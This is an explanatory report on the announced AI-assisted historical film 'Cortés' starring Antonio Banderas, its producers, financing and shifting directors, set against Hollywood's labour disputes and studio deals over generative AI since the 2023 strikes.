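# Antonio Banderas, the AI-assisted film "Cortés" and Hollywood's dispute over AI

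## What was announced in October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Utopai Studios and Ex Machina Studios announced that the Spanish actor Antonio Banderas would play the conquistador Hernán Cortés in *Cortés*, a feature film about the Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire. Both companies are AI studios, production companies that build generative AI into how they make films or series. Generative AI is software trained on many examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. Hollywood's studios, performers and unions have argued over its use since the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023, and many of the newspapers that reported the casting put "AI" in the headline.

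### The film and the people making it

The story begins in Cuba in 1519. Banderas, born in Málaga in 1960 and an Oscar nominee for *Pain and Glory*, plays Cortés as a soldier hungry for glory who takes command of an expedition to the Yucatán. On the coast of what is now Mexico he meets Marina, an enslaved Indigenous woman with a gift for languages, better known as La Malinche. She becomes indispensable to his advance. *Antonio Banderas to star in AI feature film 'Cortes'* (webindia123, 2026) quotes the official summary from the trade magazine Variety, in which she watches him change "from a daring outlaw into a self-anointed messiah".

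The film's ending is less clear. In the spring of 2026, K5 International, the agent selling the film to distributors, was offering two different synopses. The one on its own page continues through the imprisonment of the emperor Moctezuma, a rebellion and a famine to the ruin of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. The one in The Film Catalogue, an online catalogue for film buyers, ends on a ridge above the city, with Cortés whispering that destiny now begins. The difference matters because the film's makers talk so much about cost, and the longer version needs the city's streets, its crowds and a war inside it, not just a view from the ridge.

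Nicholas Kazan, an Oscar nominee for *Reversal of Fortune* (1990) and the son of the director Elia Kazan, wrote the screenplay. In a statement on Utopai Studios' page for *Cortés*, he says he has been trying to tell the story for more than 30 years and that it was always "too big, too expensive, just always 'too.'" He lists the fall of Tenochtitlan among the events of the time, which suggests the longer plot but doesn't confirm it. He acknowledges that many of the facts are disputed and says the aim is to tell "one story – not the story". Screen Daily once reported that Banderas had been cast as Cortés in *Conquistador*, a $40 million Spanish-language film with a screenplay by Kazan.

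The October announcement named Paul Mignot as director. Mignot is French and had co-directed the historical film *Vaincre ou mourir*, as Souvestre (2026) noted in *Antonio Banderas*. In November, Alex Proyas, the director of *The Crow*, *Dark City* and *I, Robot*, took over. GeekTyrant's *Alex Proyas Takes Over Directing AI-Enabled Historical Epic CORTÉS Starring Antonio Banderas* quoted a production statement that Mignot "remains attached to the project in another capacity", and added that nobody had explained the change. Proyas had not directed a feature for ten years, as Piwoński (2026) noted in *Reżyser kultowego filmu science fiction, często porównywanego do Matrixa, wraca*. Others had been lined up to direct before Mignot. Utopai had earlier planned the film as the directing debut of the production designer Kirk Petruccelli, and K5 was listing Martin Weisz as director at the end of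 April 2026.

K5's April page already listed Banderas in the title role, so film buyers could have read about his casting half a year before the October announcement made it official. The announcement came with a new director and a publicity campaign.

The two co-producers, Utopai and Ex Machina, are linked through Marco Weber. He runs Ex Machina, which dates from January 2026. Cecilia Shen, a co-founder of Utopai, runs that company, which is based in Mountain View, California. Weber was co-chief executive alongside Shen when Utopai took its present name in 2025, according to World Screen's *AI Tech Startup Rebrands as Utopai Studios*. Utopai still bills *Cortés* as "a Marco Weber production for Utopai Studios".

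### Places, money and dates

The October reports put the production in Paris. Diario de Cultura's *Antonio Banderas interpretará a Hernán Cortés en una superproducción sobre la conquista* (2026), which reprinted an article from the news site Infobae, added that there would be further shooting in Spain. Variety India's *Utopai Is Revolutionizing Storytelling*, a sponsored text from about August 2026, said the company planned to shoot in Spain in September. GeekTyrant wrote in November that production had begun "in Paris and Spain a few weeks ago", which would fit a start in September or October and so doesn't settle whether the company kept to that schedule. None of these accounts gives the number of shooting days or says which scenes have been filmed. The phrase "in production" is also looser than usual for an AI-assisted film, since it can cover weeks of generating images as well as weeks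 of filming actors.

The evidence for the terms between the two companies is thin. Фильм Про's *ИИ, индейцы и Антонио Бандерас*, a mocking item on a Russian film site that links to Variety's article, reports that Utopai and Ex Machina each finance half of the film. It also reports that Utopai takes the United States, Canada, Asia, the Middle East and Africa, while Ex Machina sells the film in Europe, Latin America and Australia. The fuller accounts in Diario de Cultura and webindia123 omit the financing and the territories. Utopai's page for the film adds only that K5 handles international sales. K5 has a wider partnership with Ex Machina, so its role is consistent with the reported split but does not confirm it.

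Some of the money may have come from pre-sales, in which a distributor buys the rights to a film in a territory before the film is finished. Producers often use these contracts to raise the budget. World Screen reported in 2025 that *Cortés*, which then had a different director, had already found buyers this way. The October reports do not include a budget, so nobody outside the companies can work out how much the use of AI saves.

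The release date has become vaguer with time. The Film Catalogue gave 2026 as the year of completion. Utopai promised a wide theatrical release in 2027 in a sponsored text, and the October press reports repeated that year. But the 12 November version of Utopai's page for the film listed the release as "To be announced". Ten days later, *Productions*, Utopai Studios' list of current projects, used the same words for *Cortés*, while the company's animated comedy *The Most Serious Fart* was dated 2027. Utopai has not announced a delay. The change of director may be a reason for caution about the date, but this is a guess.

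### What Banderas has agreed to

The phrase "team up with" in The News International's *Antonio Banderas becomes latest celebrity to team up with AI studio* (2026) could mean a job, an investment or a licence to copy an actor's face. EFE, the Spanish news agency, went a little further in a report published by Cooperativa as *Antonio Banderas será Hernán Cortés en una película que usará IA* (2026), where the subheading described the actor as "backing" a project made with AI. Webindia123, following Variety, called his involvement a "stamp of approval".

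The sources establish that Banderas is the lead actor, but not whether he holds a stake in Utopai or a share of the film's profits. The basketball player Carmelo Anthony invested in Utopai through his production company and became what Utopai calls a strategic partner, according to the sponsored text in Variety India. That text, Diario de Cultura's long account and Utopai's page for the film mention no similar arrangement for Banderas.

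The companies' published descriptions of *Cortés* also do not mention a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a real performer's face, body or voice. The terms of Banderas's contract are not public. A replica could, for example, place Cortés in a battle that Banderas never filmed. In an article on AI characters, IBM cites a recent example of a replica, an AI-generated performance by Val Kilmer presented in 2026 at CinemaCon, a convention for cinema owners.

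Banderas, a famous living actor, is part of the companies' case that AI production leaves room for people. Shen said that he "brings the humanity needed at the centre of it", and Weber expected an imposing, complex and "deeply human" Cortés. Banderas's Cortés is not a synthetic performer, meaning a computer-made character that looks like a human actor without copying any particular person. The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, created by the company Particle6, which is building a feature film called *Misaligned* around the character.

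These distinctions matter in Hollywood because SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors and other media performers, bargains over replicas and synthetic performers. In the Variety India text, Utopai expected *Space Nation*, a science-fiction series it is making with Ex Machina, to proceed "in alignment with Hollywood guilds". It gave no such assurance about *Cortés*, a Paris-based production, so it is unclear which union agreements, if any, cover the film.

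### "Created with AI" or made with AI tools

Newspapers described the film differently. In Mexico, El Financiero's *Antonio Banderas conquistará México* (2026) called it "created with AI" in its headline, and Arteaga (2026), in *Antonio Banderas interpretará a Hernán Cortés en una película hecha con IA*, wrote "made with AI". Other outlets used milder wording. La Capital's *Antonio Banderas interpretará a Hernán Cortés en una película con IA* (2026) called it a film "with AI". In Spain, Libertad Digital's *Antonio Banderas dará vida a Hernán Cortés en un filme épico* (2026) said the epic would "also" use AI, which makes AI sound like only one part of the production. Cooperativa used both kinds of wording on one page, with "will use AI" in the headline and "made with AI" just below it.

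An AI-assisted film has human performers or artists, and AI makes or alters part of what the audience sees or hears, while an AI-generated film consists mainly of images made by AI. By the companies' account, *Cortés* is AI-assisted. Utopai writes that it will use "AI-enabled production tools" to help overcome the limits of scale and cost that kept the story off the screen, while the filmmakers stay in control of the creative process. Ex Machina says its purpose is the "ethical, artist-first integration" of AI into films and series.

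The role of AI varies widely across Utopai's titles. In *Half Moon*, a live-action drama shot in Germany, AI supports "select visual elements". *Journey to the West: The Lost Five Hundred Years*, a series made with the Chinese company Huace, is generated mainly with AI. The sponsored text places *Cortés* somewhere between the two, with AI "helping realize the scale".

Piwoński says that AI will help recreate the Aztec Empire by producing digital environments, and the public descriptions give little more detail than that. The filmmakers will probably use a video model, a generative AI system that produces moving images from text, pictures or other video. As a hypothetical example, a designer might paint Tenochtitlan on its lake and use a video model to turn the painting into a moving shot with canoes and smoke. A conventional production would need sets, extras and months of visual-effects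 work to create that shot. Banderas could then perform on a stage in Paris and appear in front of the result. Viewers might consider such a film live action or mostly artificial, depending on how many shots contained anything real besides the actors.

One piece of evidence supports the stronger headlines. The Film Catalogue's spring entry classes *Cortés* as "Action/Adventure, Animation", a label that buyers would not expect on an ordinary costume drama. The label may reflect an earlier plan for the film, or the seller may have used it to warn buyers that computers will make much of the picture. Utopai lists *Cortés* as a "Theatrical Feature" and reserves "Theatrical Feature Animation" for *The Most Serious Fart*. Until the companies publish the share of shots that AI generates, or release some footage, "AI-assisted" is the safer description because no one has shown enough to support "created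 with AI".

AI can also be used before a film's final images are made. Previsualization is a rough animated version of scenes, used to plan them. A director would normally want it for battle scenes, no matter who produced the finished shots. World Screen reported in 2025 that Utopai had formed an alliance with Opsis, a previsualization firm whose credits include *Game of Thrones*, and that Utopai's own technology turned previsualization into video. Utopai now has a system called PAI for planning, generating and revising long video. It mentions PAI in connection with *Half Moon*, but its published text on *Cortés* mentions only AI-enabled tools.

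The number of articles repeating the companies' description adds little to its credibility. Diario de Cultura quoted Utopai's website on scale and cost, La Capital drew on the same website, and many reports repeated Shen's remark that *Cortés* is exactly why the company exists. Фильм Про, a rare dissenter, dismissed the executives' praise as the usual studio flattery with a taste of silicon and said that possibly nothing good would come of the film.

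### Banderas on AI

On 28 September, two weeks before the announcement, Banderas spoke publicly about AI in Málaga, where he was accepting an award marking the 60th anniversary of the city's San Miguel brewery. According to Libertad Digital's *Banderas* (2026), he said that in a time of artificial intelligence, when people do not know "if what we see is real", theatre "is a refuge for truth". He said this was because theatre has an objective reality, one group of people in front of another, and that this will never change.

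The remark looks awkward beside the casting news, and Libertad Digital sharpened it by presenting Banderas as a defender of the stage against technological dehumanisation, but his quoted words are narrower than that. He was talking about his return to Málaga after almost three decades abroad, the heart attack that changed his outlook, and the Teatro del Soho, the theatre that came out of both. He contrasted a live audience with a screen whose images people can no longer trust. He did not condemn the use of AI in films in the quoted remarks, and an actor could believe what he said and still take the part of Cortés. He had probably taken it already, since K5 was advertising him in the role in April. Still, a film with an AI-made Tenochtitlan will raise the doubt he described, whether what we see is real, for its audience.

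The quotations on the day of the announcement came from Shen, Weber and Kazan. The News International opened its article by saying that Banderas "has already chosen his side" in Hollywood's dispute over AI, but noted in the same article that he had yet to express his views publicly on working with an AI studio.

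## From the 2023 strikes to open use of AI by the studios

The sides in that dispute formed in 2023, when Hollywood's writers and then its actors went on strike. Both unions demanded limits on AI. They bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios, streaming services and production companies. The AMPTP first offered the writers an annual meeting about AI. By the autumn of 2026, Netflix had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles, and Disney had agreed to work with the software company Adobe to develop AI models of Disney's own characters and settings.

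### The writers' strike

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers. In a chart of demands dated 1 May 2023, the day before its strike began, the WGA proposed banning the use of AI to write or rewrite scripts or as source material, and banning companies from training AI on its members' scripts (WGA, 2023). The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios, rejected these proposals and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology.

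Writers feared, in part, that a studio could have software write a poor first draft and then hire a writer to repair it for a rewrite fee, which is lower than the fee for an original screenplay. In a statement on 4 May, AMPTP (2023) argued that writers wanted to use the technology, and that the existing contract limited the word "writer" to people, so AI-generated material could not earn a writing credit. That addressed the worry about credit but not about pay, since a studio could deny the software a credit and still offer the human a rewrite fee. The AMPTP also said that nobody can copyright AI material, which gave the studios their own reason to be careful with AI scripts.

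The strike ended on 27 September 2023 with an agreement that restricted how studios could use AI. According to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to members' rights, software does not count as a writer, and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that earns pay and credit. A writer who receives an unpublished AI-generated screenplay from a company therefore counts as its first writer, and the company cannot pay the lower rate for a rewrite. The company must also disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company cannot require it. A writer interviewed by LAist described the provision on writers' use of AI as a way of staying open to the future, but added, "Every writer I know loathes it."

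The agreement did not prohibit all uses of AI, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. A studio could still use AI to generate a script if it told the writer and paid a first writer's fee. The guild had asked for a ban on training AI on its members' work but did not get one. WGA (2023) told members only that it reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already prohibited such training.

In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, urging them to stop what it called the theft of writers' work by AI. In 2025 the guild's magazine, Written By, urged the studios to "come off the sidelines". Some studios later sued AI companies for copyright infringement. The writers' 2026 contract requires companies to notify the guild when they license scripts for training.

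### The quarrel over scanned actors

SAG-AFTRA announced its strike on 13 July 2023. Gizmodo reported that at the press conference its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, accused the companies of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for one day and then use the scans "for the rest of eternity" in any project, without consent or further pay. This accusation dominated much of the argument that followed. A production may need hundreds of background actors, or extras, who rarely speak, so a library of reusable scans could replace a great deal of paid work.

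The AMPTP denied this the same day. In its *Statement From Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers Regarding False Claim* (2023), it said the companies' proposal let them use a background actor's replica only in the film for which the actor had been hired. Any other use would require the actor's consent and a negotiated payment, with a minimum.

SAG-AFTRA repeated the charge in *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023), a letter to members dated 17 July, but now described the payment for the scan as "half a day's labor". The union's negotiators added that the companies wanted to change leading actors' dialogue and create new scenes without informed consent, and to train AI on performances without consent or pay. A day later, the companies said in the AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023) that they would seek specific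 consent in advance both to make a replica and to use it, and would seek consent again, and pay, for any later use. They said these terms also covered extras.

None of these statements reproduced the proposal, so they do not show who described it correctly. The union's figure for the pay changed within four days, which weakens its account a little. The companies were precise about reuse but did not answer the charge about training. Both of their statements also referred to a "current" proposal, so the two sides may have been describing different drafts.

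### What the actors' contract required

The actors' strike lasted 118 days, until a tentative agreement on 8 November 2023. The agreement's AI terms deal mainly with digital replicas. According to *Digital Replicas 101*, a SAG-AFTRA guide for members, a producer who wants to scan an actor must give 48 hours' notice, or notice at the time of hiring if the job begins sooner. The producer must also provide a "reasonably specific description of the intended use", and the actor must sign or initial the consent separately from the standard terms.

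Consent covers only the project that the producer has named. To use the replica in another film, the producer must ask again before that use and cannot get the permission when first hiring the actor. For a planned group of films such as a trilogy, however, the producer may ask for everything at the start, but must identify each film, describe the use in each and employ the actor in all of them. Consent does not automatically end when an actor dies. If the actor died without giving it, the producer needs permission from the estate or the union.

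Payment depends on whose replica it is and where the producer uses it:

| Replica and use | What the producer owes |
|---|---|
| Principal actor, in the film for which the producer made the replica | Pay for the days the actor would have worked, at the actor's own daily rate or the union's daily minimum, whichever is higher, plus residuals (payments for later showings) |
| Principal actor, in a different film | A negotiated fee, with the daily minimum as the floor, plus residuals |
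| Background actor, as an extra in the same film | Nothing beyond the pay for making the replica |
| Background actor, in a principal role | A principal actor's pay for the estimated days, plus residuals where they would be due |
| Replica made without the actor's participation | A negotiated fee, with no minimum |

If an actor on a daily rate films for four days and the producer then uses a replica in scenes that would have taken two more days, the producer owes six days' pay. The producer owes nothing extra if the actor's existing fee would have covered the additional days, or if the replica appears in a scene that the actor also performed in person.

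Actors on "Schedule F", contract terms the union designed for stars with more bargaining power, also get no automatic payment for a replica. If this contract covered a film like *Cortés*, the producers would need the consent of a lead on those terms to use a replica in a battle scene, but the lead would have to negotiate any extra money individually.

A producer also needs consent to alter a recorded performance digitally. The exceptions are broad, and the union explains them with the phrase "fix it in post". They cover changes to wardrobe, noise, timing and continuity, some adjustments to dialogue, and changes to lip movements for a foreign-language version.

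Extras got one protection of their own. The union's contract already required producers to hire a set number of human extras before filling a crowd any other way, and replicas cannot count toward that number. But a historical epic may show thousands of people in one shot, and the rule does not require human extras beyond the set number.

The rules for synthetic performers are more limited. A producer who plans to use one in place of a human actor must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024), a SAG-AFTRA bulletin for members, says the union can bargain over "appropriate consideration", which may include more than money. The union's explanations give no fixed notice period or minimum price. A producer must also get an actor's consent before entering that actor's name into an AI system to give a character one of the actor's recognisable features, such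 as their eyes. A character voiced by a living actor does not count as synthetic.

The union said in the same bulletin that it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers. That changed, and the actors' 2026 contract is stricter. The union can now seek more in damages than a human actor would have earned for the part, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

### What the critics said

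Shaan Sharma, a member of SAG-AFTRA's national board, voted against the agreement because he thought the right to consent would be worth little in practice. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). "It's coercion." An actor who needed the job would have to accept the scan.

The union later confirmed the fact on which this argument rests. In another bulletin, *A.I. Consent* (2024), SAG-AFTRA addressed whether a producer can refuse to hire someone who declines a scan, and said "the short answer is yes". It argued that producers had always been able to do this and had already done it, often with last-minute demands on set, while actors would now know in advance and could decide whether they wanted the job. Advance notice is a real improvement for someone with other offers, but it changes little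 for an extra with none, and Sharma's objection seems strongest in that case.

Other dissenters worried about the wording of the contract, which waives consent when the picture or soundtrack "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". They feared that the companies would decide what "substantially" meant. "Reasonably specific" drew the same complaint, and the union responded by predicting that an arbitrator would read that phrase as requiring a specific description. Members also complained that they had to vote on an 18-page summary because the full contract was not available. Sharma, who had read the whole text, partly defended the union on this point, explaining that its staff and the AMPTP's still had to finish the drafting together.

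Crabtree-Ireland did not claim the protections were perfect. However long the strike had gone on, he said, "I can guarantee you we couldn't have stopped AI," and he believed the union's leverage had already peaked. Fran Drescher, the union's president, argued that it needed some language in the contract now to build on in later negotiations.

Members ratified the agreement in December. SAG-AFTRA reported 78.33% in favour on a turnout of 38.15%, so about 30% of eligible members voted yes and about 8% voted no. AI was the main reason for the dissent, according to Fortune (2023). It is hard to know what most actors thought of the AI terms, because turnout was low and the vote also covered wages and streaming pay.

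### Early uses and uncertain partnerships

On 21 June 2023, seven weeks into the writers' strike, the Disney company Marvel launched its series *Secret Invasion* on Disney+ with opening credits made partly with AI, and VentureBeat (2023) reported an immediate backlash. Method Studios, the visual-effects firm that made the credits, replied that no artist had lost a job because of the work. It had assigned eight employees to the series, including an art director, an animator and an "AI Technical Director", according to TVLine's *Secret Invasion's Opening Credits, Created With AI, Cost 'No Artists' Jobs'*. This is evidence that people made the sequence using AI as one of several tools, but it doesn't show how many people the firm would have needed without AI.

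In September 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, became the first sizeable Hollywood studio to sign a public agreement with a maker of AI video models. It gave the New York company Runway access to its film and television library to train a custom model, which its filmmakers would use to plan scenes and create effects. The writers had failed to get a rule on this kind of training a year earlier.

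In July 2025, Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that the Argentine series *The Eternaut* contained the company's first finished footage made with generative AI, a shot of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. Netflix disclosed this voluntarily, whereas Marvel had faced questions about its credits after the fact.

In its largest early AI agreement, Disney agreed in December 2025 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Fans would have been able to make short videos with the characters, but the licence excluded actors' faces and voices. OpenAI decided in March 2026 to shut Sora down, which ended both the investment and the licence. The episode showed that a studio that plans around another company's video model risks the supplier discontinuing it.

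### The purchases of 2026

In the same month, Netflix bought InterPositive, which builds AI tools for film and television production, for $587 million, according to eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. Ben Affleck co-founded the company in 2022, and it had fewer than 20 employees. AFP described the purchase as the moment a floodgate opened.

Lionsgate expanded its partnership with Runway in early June by taking a stake in the company, and the two now plan to develop creative projects together. AFP mentioned no finished film from their earlier partnership, so the stake is better evidence of Lionsgate's continued interest than of results. Days later, Google invested in A24, the independent studio behind *Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

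Smaller producers were making similar arrangements. In April the production company Wonder Project had formed a joint venture called Innovative Dreams with Luma, a competitor of Runway. The venture films actors without a green screen or motion-capture suits and places them in an AI-generated setting. The background can be ready minutes after a take, so the director can review it and shoot again while the cast is still there.

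Better technology explains part of the change. AFP recalled that early experimenters had struggled with six-fingered hands and badly moving mouths, and judged that AI video, even with human characters, had since "crossed a real threshold". Runway had claimed in May that its technology was often good enough "to become invisible". But Runway sells the technology, and AFP was mostly looking at advertisements and short films, which are easier for a video model to produce than a two-hour feature.

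Netflix supplied the best figure for actual use. In mid-July Sarandos told investors that the company had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles, mostly in post-production. The InterPositive purchase was only four months old and probably accounts for little of that total. The figure doesn't measure how much of each title AI made, so a series in which AI helped with the colour of a few scenes could count the same as one with an AI-generated city. AFP's impression was that Netflix used AI mainly for peripheral production tasks, from early concept sketches to colour correction.

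### The studios' position in autumn 2026

In July AFP wrote that Paramount, Universal, Sony, Disney and Warner Bros. had "officially stayed on the sidelines". The word "officially" matters in Disney's case, given the *Secret Invasion* credits and the abandoned agreement with OpenAI. The description became harder to defend for the other studios in August, when World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* reported an agreement between a group representing the studios and TikTok's Chinese owner, which also makes video models.

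Kathleen Kennedy, the former head of Lucasfilm, had also quietly brought studio executives into talks with actors, Oscar winners and technology companies. Richard Rushfield (2026), who took part in the talks, reports in *First Look* that the group published its first framework in August and supported AI under human control. Unlike a union contract, the framework does not bind any studio.

In October the Russian site Фильм Про, summarising a Variety feature, wrote that AI had recently been almost the most toxic word in Hollywood, but that producers now talked in public about the money it saved them. It added that many viewers were still reluctant to watch the results.

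Disney committed further to AI on 9 November, when Adobe (2026) announced a multi-year alliance between the two companies. Sugue (2026), in *Adobe & Disney strike multi-year AI creative alliance*, reported that Adobe will develop custom generative models with Disney and train them on the attributes of Disney's characters, environments and visual styles. Disney also gets early access to new Adobe tools, and Adobe becomes its "Official AI Innovation Partner". Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, quoted the companies' description of the models as "human-centered and artist-led".

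Utopai and Ex Machina use similar language about *Cortés*, but Disney's stated plans are more cautious. According to Adobe's summary of the alliance, Disney will use the technology in its innovation labs and in developing theme parks and cruise ships, chiefly to explore concepts. Sugue's report adds "parts of Disney's production pipeline", which could include films. The published terms are broad enough to cover both early sketches that audiences never see and finished shots.

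## How an unfilmed screenplay became an AI production

Nicholas Kazan said in 2025 that he had been trying to get a film about Cortés made for more than 30 years, so his first attempts date from the mid-1990s at the latest. About ten years later, one attempt got as far as having a director, a starting month and a star, Antonio Banderas.

### The first version with Banderas

Banderas signed on to *Conquistador*, Kazan's Spanish-language version, according to AceShowbiz's *Banderas Signed on to Play Spanish Conqueror*. The Brazilian director Andrucha Waddington planned to begin in September and shoot across Spain, Mexico and South America, according to GamesRadar+'s *Antonio Banderas conquers all*. Parts of the dialogue would be in Mayan and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs, and CinemaBlend's *Banderas Beats Up Aztecs* told Americans to expect subtitles. The reports are undated, but CinemaBlend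 also mentioned that *Take the Lead*, a dance film with Banderas, would be in cinemas the next weekend, and that film opened in the United States in April 2006.

*Conquistador* never reached cinemas, and it is unclear why, or how much of its screenplay survives in the current one. But the two projects share a writer, a star and a starting point, Cuba in 1519. By joining an AI studio's film, Banderas returned to a part he had accepted 20 years earlier. He was 45 then and is 66 now, while Cortés was in his mid-thirties when he sailed.

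### How an independent epic raises money

The subject is expensive to film partly because so little of the setting still exists. Mexico City stands on the site of Tenochtitlan and most of the lake around it is gone, so a production has to build the Aztec capital on a set or on a computer. It also needs ships, horses, armour and two armies. A large studio can pay for this itself and spread the risk over a year's releases, but an independent producer has to raise the money elsewhere, usually from several sources, before anyone knows whether the film will be good.

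Pre-sales are one of the main ways to finance a film. The producer puts together a package, typically a script, a director and one or two well-known actors, and hires a sales agent such as K5 International. The agent offers the package to distributors at trade markets, including the one at Cannes in May and the American Film Market in November. A distributor that wants the film agrees to a minimum price for the rights in its country, pays a small part on signing and owes the rest when it receives the finished film. The producer takes the signed contracts to a bank, which lends against the remaining payments. When the distributors pay, the bank recovers its loan and the agent takes a commission.

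If a German distributor agrees to pay $3 million for an epic, with 20% on signing, the producer gets $600,000 at once and can borrow somewhat less than the remaining $2.4 million from a bank against the contract. At that price, the producer would need 14 contracts to reach $40 million, the reported budget of *Conquistador*, but most countries are smaller markets than Germany. Subtitles would have lowered the price in many of them, and K5 offered the new *Cortés* in English.

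The contracts also limit what the producer can change. They often name the director and lead actors and set a delivery date, and a distributor may refuse to pay if the producer departs from these terms without permission. Banks and insurers are wary of epics because an epic is more likely than a small drama to run late or over budget.

AI could help mainly by reducing the amount of money the producer has to raise. A film that costs $10 million needs a few good contracts, so the producer can start shooting sooner. But a distributor who has never bought an AI-assisted film may doubt that the producer can deliver it at the promised quality.

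### Cybever becomes Utopai

Cecilia Shen and Jie Yang met at X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, and founded the software company Cybever in 2022. According to Forbes' *Meet The 25-Year-Old Vying To Become Hollywood’s First AI Movie Mogul* (2026), Cybever's first tools used AI to generate 3D environments for video games, and the founders then saw a use for them in film and television. Forbes put the company's revenue at $750,000 in 2024 and estimated $7.5 million for the first half of 2025. Shen told the magazine that selling tools as a new kind of visual-effects company was not "sexy", and that to build a $10 billion company "you have to become a studio".

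Cybever became Utopai Studios in the late summer of 2025, probably on 26 August. Utopai Studios (2025) dated its post about the new name both 26 August and 15 September. Forbes places Shen's decision in August, so 15 September may only be the day the company added the post to its website.

Utopai's first two projects came from Marco Weber, who had been Cybever's acting chairman and became a partner and co-chief executive. Forbes reported that he controlled the rights to both *Cortés* and a science-fiction series, now called *Space Nation*. *Utopai Studios Launches With Historical Epic ‘Cortés’ and Sci-Fi Series Project ‘Space’* listed two more filmmakers in the management. Kirk Petruccelli, the production designer of *Blade* and *The Patriot*, was chief creative officer and would direct *Cortés*. Martin Weisz was chief workflow officer and would direct the series. Because its own executives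 were directing both projects, Utopai didn't have to look for outside directors, but K5 had no famous director to promote to distributors.

K5 formed an exclusive joint venture with Utopai to represent all its productions. It planned to present the series in October 2025 at MIPCOM, a television market in Cannes, and the film in November at the American Film Market. Henrik Fett, chief executive of Opsis, Utopai's previsualization partner, said the two companies would combine Opsis's methods with generative tools and keep filmmakers in control.

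K5's catalogue entries for the November market listed *Cortés* as two films, which is why two different synopses were in circulation the following spring. The first film ends on a ridge above Tenochtitlan. The second, listed in The Film Catalogue as *Cortés - Part 2*, contained the revolt, the siege and most of the expensive scenes.

K5 booked a cinema in Los Angeles on 12 November to show buyers a promotional reel for *Cortés* and *Space Nation*. The Film Catalogue's *Utopai Studios x K5 International Promo* named Weisz as the director and had only placeholder letters for the cast. World Screen described *Cortés* as presold at the time of the rebrand. Any distributor who had already bought it had apparently done so without a publicly announced star.

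### Weber leaves and founds Ex Machina

Weber left Utopai in January 2026 and founded Ex Machina Studios with Weisz and Tom Ryan, a co-founder of the free streaming service Pluto TV. Forbes added details about Weber and his company to its article after publication but gave no reason for the split. The break can't have been complete, since the two companies went on making both projects together and Ryan was also an early investor in Utopai. Roland Emmerich, the director of *Independence Day*, was another early investor in Utopai.

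Forbes reported that Weber took *Space Nation* with him, while Utopai stayed on as co-producer and technology supplier with a percentage of the profits. On 20 May the companies announced that Globoplay, the streaming service of the Brazilian broadcaster Globo, had acquired the series for Brazil and would co-produce it. The series follows young pilots who defend Earth from an alien attack. Weisz directs all eight episodes and wrote the series with Vanessa Coifman. Forbes described Emmerich as in charge of the series, but he has no such role in the companies' announcements.

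Utopai Studios (2026) said in the same announcement that its AI system would be "one of the production tools" on the series and that most of the work would be done in Los Angeles. In August, sponsored text in Variety India, which gives the company's own account, said that principal production was under way. The Globoplay agreement is better evidence of demand than the general claims of 2025 because it names a buyer, which has also joined the production. Forbes also reported pre-sales by Ex Machina to Globo and to ZDF Studios, the commercial arm of a German public broadcaster, at the prices usually paid for work made without AI.

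Who was in charge of *Cortés* is less clear. In the spring K5 named Ex Machina as the only production company, while Utopai Studios presented the film on its website as a co-production. The May announcement put *Cortés* on Ex Machina's slate. By August Utopai was promoting it as one of its own first projects, with Weber as producer. The equal financing that Фильм Про reported in October would make the two companies partners, but it doesn't show which owns the rights to Kazan's screenplay.

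The May announcement also promised that all projects would proceed "in active alignment with Hollywood guilds", which appeared to include *Cortés*. The August text gave that assurance only for *Space Nation*. By then, *Cortés* had a French director and a base in Paris.

Ex Machina was meanwhile building a slate on the same idea, pairing well-known filmmakers with stories that would normally cost too much to film. On 29 April it announced *Paradise Lost*, which Roger Avary, a co-writer of *Pulp Fiction*, will adapt from John Milton's poem. Avary had worked on the big-budget *Beowulf* and said the new film would cost "a fraction" as much, The Playlist's *‘Paradise Lost’* (2026) reported. Alex Proyas's *Heaven*, a dark satire, was offered for pre-sale at Cannes with plans to use generative AI for cheaper effects, according to Film Stories' *I, Robot director Alex Proyas is making a new, ‘AI-enabled’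 sci-fi film*. Proyas already had this project with Weber's company when he replaced Mignot as director of *Cortés*, which GeekTyrant reported in November.

### How the project changed

The plan for *Cortés* changed several times in the year before the October announcement:

| Date | Plan | Director | Lead actor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two films of about 100 minutes | Kirk Petruccelli | None named | Barraclough |
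| November 2025 | Two films of 120 minutes | Martin Weisz | None named | The Film Catalogue |
| April 2026 | One synopsis covering the whole conquest | Martin Weisz | Antonio Banderas | K5 |
| August 2026 | One theatrical feature | Paul Mignot | None named | Variety India |

Directors often leave films before shooting, and two of these changes have plausible explanations. Weisz had eight episodes of *Space Nation* to direct, and that production was under way by August. Mignot is French, which suits a film based in Paris. If Petruccelli and Weber fell out, it didn't last, since Dark Horizons' *Avary Planning An AI “Paradise Lost” Film* names Petruccelli as an executive producer of *Paradise Lost*. The companies have not confirmed any of these reasons, but the turnover suggests that for *Cortés* they put the script and the production method ahead of the choice of director.

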